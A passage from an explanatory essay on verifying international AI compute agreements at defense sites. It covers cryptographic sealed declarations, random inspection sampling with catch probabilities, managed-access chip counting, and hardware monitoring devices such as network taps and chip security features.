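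A state could use the same proof to show that it is within a ceiling without declaring its total. If the ceiling is 60,000, the rival divides a seal of 60,000 by the product of the site seals. The result is a seal of the unused allowance, here 10,000, and the state proves that this number isn't negative. The rival learns only that the total in the state's sealed records is within the limit, which is close to what Daley means by filterable monitoring.

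### Consistency is not truth

If a state seals a count of 8,000 for a site with 28,000 chips, the seal and the range proof are still valid, and the total still matches the sealed values. Gopalakrishna regards this gap between the sealed value and the real one as the binding limitation of such systems. He proposes reading the value inside a protected part of a processor, which certifies the program that did the reading, but he has tested this only against a mock certifying authority. For a defense cluster, some trusted device would have to count the chips inside a building that the declaring state controls.

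Another possible answer is to use records that a state needs for itself. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, propose a sealed "passport" for each warhead, with a new entry whenever its owner moves, repairs or dismantles it. A short proof shows that each entry follows the treaty's rules, and the other side can later ask to see selected fields. The data come from the inventory systems that the United States and Russia already run. Perry and Zhukov argue that both countries keep these systems accurate because a misplaced warhead is dangerous and foreign intelligence might expose false records. Their team showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023.

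The argument is weaker for chips, since losing track of 200 accelerators doesn't put anyone in danger. But a ministry still keeps purchase and repair records, and a false entry would have to agree with all of them.

Perry and Zhukov's design runs every record through both an American and a Russian hash function, so that neither government has to trust the other's standard. A US-Chinese version could pair an American function with the Chinese standard SM3. Their design also sends a new seal after each event, and they acknowledge that a rival could match the timing of these seals to satellite observations. Under a compute agreement, governments would do better to file on fixed dates.

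### The escrow for North Korea

Philippe, Glaser and Felten worked out the fullest scheme for sealed site lists, using North Korea's nuclear program as the example. The United States wanted a complete declaration of sites, and North Korea had reason to fear that the declaration would serve as a target list. The scheme lays a grid of 151,200 points over the country, about a mile apart. Each point gets a sealed entry that either describes a site or records that there is none. North Korea combines the entries' digests in pairs, then repeats the process with the results until a single digest covers the whole country. Its diplomats could bring that digest to negotiations on a sheet of paper.

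To open one entry, the state reveals that entry's text and the 18 other digests needed to recompute the top one. The rest of the grid stays hidden. Entries can also have layers, so that the state reveals the type of facility first and the stock of warheads only before an inspection.

A rival that finds a cluster could use the grid, but not a bare total, to learn whether the state has declared it. The rival would supply the coordinates, and the state would have to open that entry. If the site is listed, the two sides can plan a visit. If it isn't, Philippe and colleagues would require a special inspection to show that nothing prohibited is there. A state that expects such requests has a reason to make its list complete from the start.

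The scheme is a proposal, and no state is known to have adopted it. Its digests can't be added together, so a defense total would need a Pedersen seal at every grid point, with a count of zero at the empty ones. The rival would then not learn how many sites there are. The United States and China each have about 80 times North Korea's area, so each would need roughly 12 million points. At the speeds Gopalakrishna measured, one processor could check all the range proofs for either country in about three and a half hours.

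### Choosing sites at random

A random draw from 12 million grid points would almost always pick an empty one, so for visits the state would have to provide a second, shuffled list with one seal for each site. This list reveals the number of sites. The product of its seals must equal the product of the seals on the grid. When the draw picks an entry, the state opens that entry's seal and the seal of the grid point listed in it, and the two must match.

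Neither side should control the draw, because the rival would choose the sites it most wanted to see and the state would choose those it least minded showing. Instead, each could seal a random number, and the sum of the two, once opened, would select the sites. UNIDIR's *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, suggests using public random number generators to choose which missile silos a state should show to be empty.

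Suppose that 4 of a state's 40 entries are false and inspectors visit 6 sites. The chance that every visit misses is

36/40 × 35/39 × 34/38 × 33/37 × 32/36 × 31/35 ≈ 0.51,

so they catch at least one false entry with a probability of 49 percent. In general, for N entries, F of them false, and n visits,

P(catch) = 1 − C(N − F, n) ÷ C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The table gives the result for 40 entries. Its last column uses the number of inspections that New START allowed each year.

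| False entries | 6 visits | 12 visits | 18 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 30% | 45% |
| 4 | 49% | 78% | 92% |
| 8 | 76% | 96% | over 99% |

The top row is worrying because a single computing site can hold far more chips than its entry shows, whereas cheating on a single missile under New START gained a state very little. A state could declare 500 chips at a site, keep 20,000 there, and go undetected through six visits 85 percent of the time.

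Satellites help most in that case. Sampling is better for catching many small understatements, which satellites would miss. Every entry should have the same chance of selection. If the draw favored sites with large declared counts, a state could make a site less likely to be selected by understating its count.

### Counting without logging in

Once the draw has picked a site, the host can limit what inspectors see there, which arms control specialists call managed access. When inspectors investigate an accusation under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for instance, the host may cover equipment, log off computers, and have inspectors choose a share of the rooms at random to inspect.

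At site B, with 30,000 chips in ordinary eight-chip servers, inspectors would count 3,750 servers. The host would first cover screens, labels and network cabling, since the cabling suggests whether a cluster trains models. Inspectors would then choose some servers at random for the host's technicians to open, and would compare the chips and serial numbers with the opened entry. Nobody would need to log in. If inspectors suspected that a chip was faster than its label indicated, the host could disconnect a server, erase it and run an agreed speed test.

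Inspectors also have to look at machines that supposedly aren't AI servers. If one in twenty of these contained accelerators, opening 60 at random would find at least one about 95 percent of the time. Extra chips might also be in a room that isn't on the plan. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks the layout of nuclear facilities for hidden rooms, including during construction.

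The state might also remove chips after the draw. Trucking 2,500 servers away overnight would be hard to hide, but removing 100 would not. The host could agree to freeze all movements as soon as the draw is made, and cameras or satellites could monitor the gates.

The choice of inspectors affects how much the rival learns. The host could vet each inspector and provide escorts. It might prefer a third party that tells the rival only whether the count matched, not the site's address. Baker and colleagues expect a state to trust a third party's motives more readily than a rival's, but such a body would take longer to set up and would lack a major power's intelligence capabilities. They suggest a compromise in which a national verification office hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews. The office could also hire them to do the counting. The CIA's penetration of inspection teams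 in Iraq shows why a host might distrust even a neutral team.

### Where mission-blindness ends

A visit reveals something about the mission even if inspectors see no screens. A cluster inside a submarine base probably does naval work, and shrouding the equipment doesn't hide the base. But a count shows only how many chips there are. If an agreement forbids certain training runs, inspectors could confirm that a site has 30,000 chips while those chips were training a forbidden model.

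One partial remedy is to limit what a cluster can do without learning what it is used for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes limiting how much data can pass between groups of chips. Links within a group of, for example, 128 chips would stay fast, while links between groups would be fast enough to deliver a running model's text but too slow for the groups to train one large model together. Inspectors would check the equipment without seeing the code.

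At 40 percent utilization, a group of 128 H100s would still reach 10^24 operations, the threshold in the MIRI draft, in about seven and a half months, though reaching 10^25 would take more than six years. The limit would suit a signals station that mostly runs translation models, but not a weapons laboratory whose simulations need fast links. A state that accepted it at some sites and refused it at others would give its rival a hint about what each site does.

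Checking what the chips actually compute requires more intrusive devices. Baker and colleagues analyze three technical kinds.

| Method | What it records | Main obstacle in 2025 | What a defense site would have to expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Samples of the data that chips or servers exchange | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips | Traffic on a classified network, unencrypted or with the key |
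| Power and other sensors | Power use, temperature, electromagnetic signals | No reliable way to turn the readings into an amount of computing | The rhythm of the work, and details of declared jobs for comparison |
| Security features in the chips | Signed logs of the code and data each chip used | Expert attackers keep breaking such features | Models, data and code, at least to a testing program |

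A tap compares the traffic between machines with what the declared job should produce. Taps farther from the chips are easier to install but see less. Sensor readings are hard to interpret because a chip may reach anywhere from under 1 percent to about 90 percent of its rated speed, depending on the work, and its power use doesn't translate simply into operations. Baker and colleagues consider sensors useful only where a fairly large margin of error is acceptable. Precise readings might require one sensor per chip, which would mean millions of devices.

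The security features are the most revealing of the three. Secure boot allows a chip to start only with approved system software, which could make the chip log its work. Confidential Computing lets an agreed program examine encrypted data without showing the data to either side. But in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in the relevant Intel and AMD technologies. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million insecure H100s would cost $120 billion.

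A state could probably circumvent all three methods unless they are researched further. Funding for that research was small when Baker and colleagues wrote, with $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of devices and an expected $2 to $10 million in 2025 for a broader group. In the one relevant pilot by then, the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined used Confidential Computing for safety tests of AI models.

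No published test from 2026 appears to apply any of these methods to a military or intelligence cluster. Gopalakrishna's 2026 prototype works, but its case study checks whether a client's stock market order is within a limit. Counting chips, by contrast, needs no new technology, and according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, inspectors could start at once if states let them in.

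Defense ministries would have strong reasons to refuse the monitoring devices. The framework of Baker and colleagues requires the host to declare its models, training data, usage data and code. A testing program might report only "pass" or "fail" to the other side, but at a signals station the usage data are the intercepts. A foreign-designed device could also hide a function for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues would address this with simple, open designs that both sides examine, random tear-downs, and strict limits on what a device can transmit. A ministry would still have to trust its own engineers to find every hidden function. The methods are also meant for work that occupies thousands of chips for months, so a small cyber operation could escape them even if they worked perfectly.

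### If the state refuses visits too

A ministry that won't hand over a list of sites may also refuse to admit foreign inspectors to six of them. This objection has some weight, since Russia ended New START inspections while still promising to observe the treaty's limits.

A visit gives away one site, while a register gives away all of them at once. A state can also stop accepting visits if relations collapse, leaving the unopened entries sealed. But visits would slowly turn the sealed list into a site register, unless a third party kept the addresses. With six random visits a year to 40 sites, the rival would have seen about 22 of them after five years and 32 after ten.

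A state could begin with sites that its rival already knows. Philippe and colleagues expect that North Korea might prefer this order, although random choice would give the United States more confidence. In the invented state with five clusters, visits to the three that a rival could probably find anyway would confirm 84 percent of the total without revealing a new address. But the state would know which entries were safe from inspection and could falsify those. Each of those sites would have to be small enough for satellites to miss, which limits how much it could hide, but a state with many small sites could still hide a large amount.

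Baker replies that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. International inspectors began with research reactors and later covered all of a state's nuclear facilities, while Washington and Moscow accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. Visits to a few less sensitive clusters could be a similar first step. But the nuclear process took decades, and the number of chips is growing much faster than the number of missiles did.

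UNIDIR describes a way around refusal that needs no treaty partner. A state would limit its silo-based missiles, seal its declaration, and let satellites confirm that randomly chosen silos are empty. This works because satellites can see into an open silo, but they can't see into a data center. A state acting alone could therefore show little about its chips, except that a site had closed, which would be visible from its cold cooling equipment.

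A state that refuses every visit could still use the seals to answer a specific accusation. A rival that suspects a building can ask the state to unseal the entry for that one grid point, which the state can do within minutes without admitting inspectors. If the entry lists a cluster, the state has confirmed that the building belongs to its defense sector. If the entry is empty, the state has declared that the building contains no defense compute, and evidence to the contrary would prove the declaration false.
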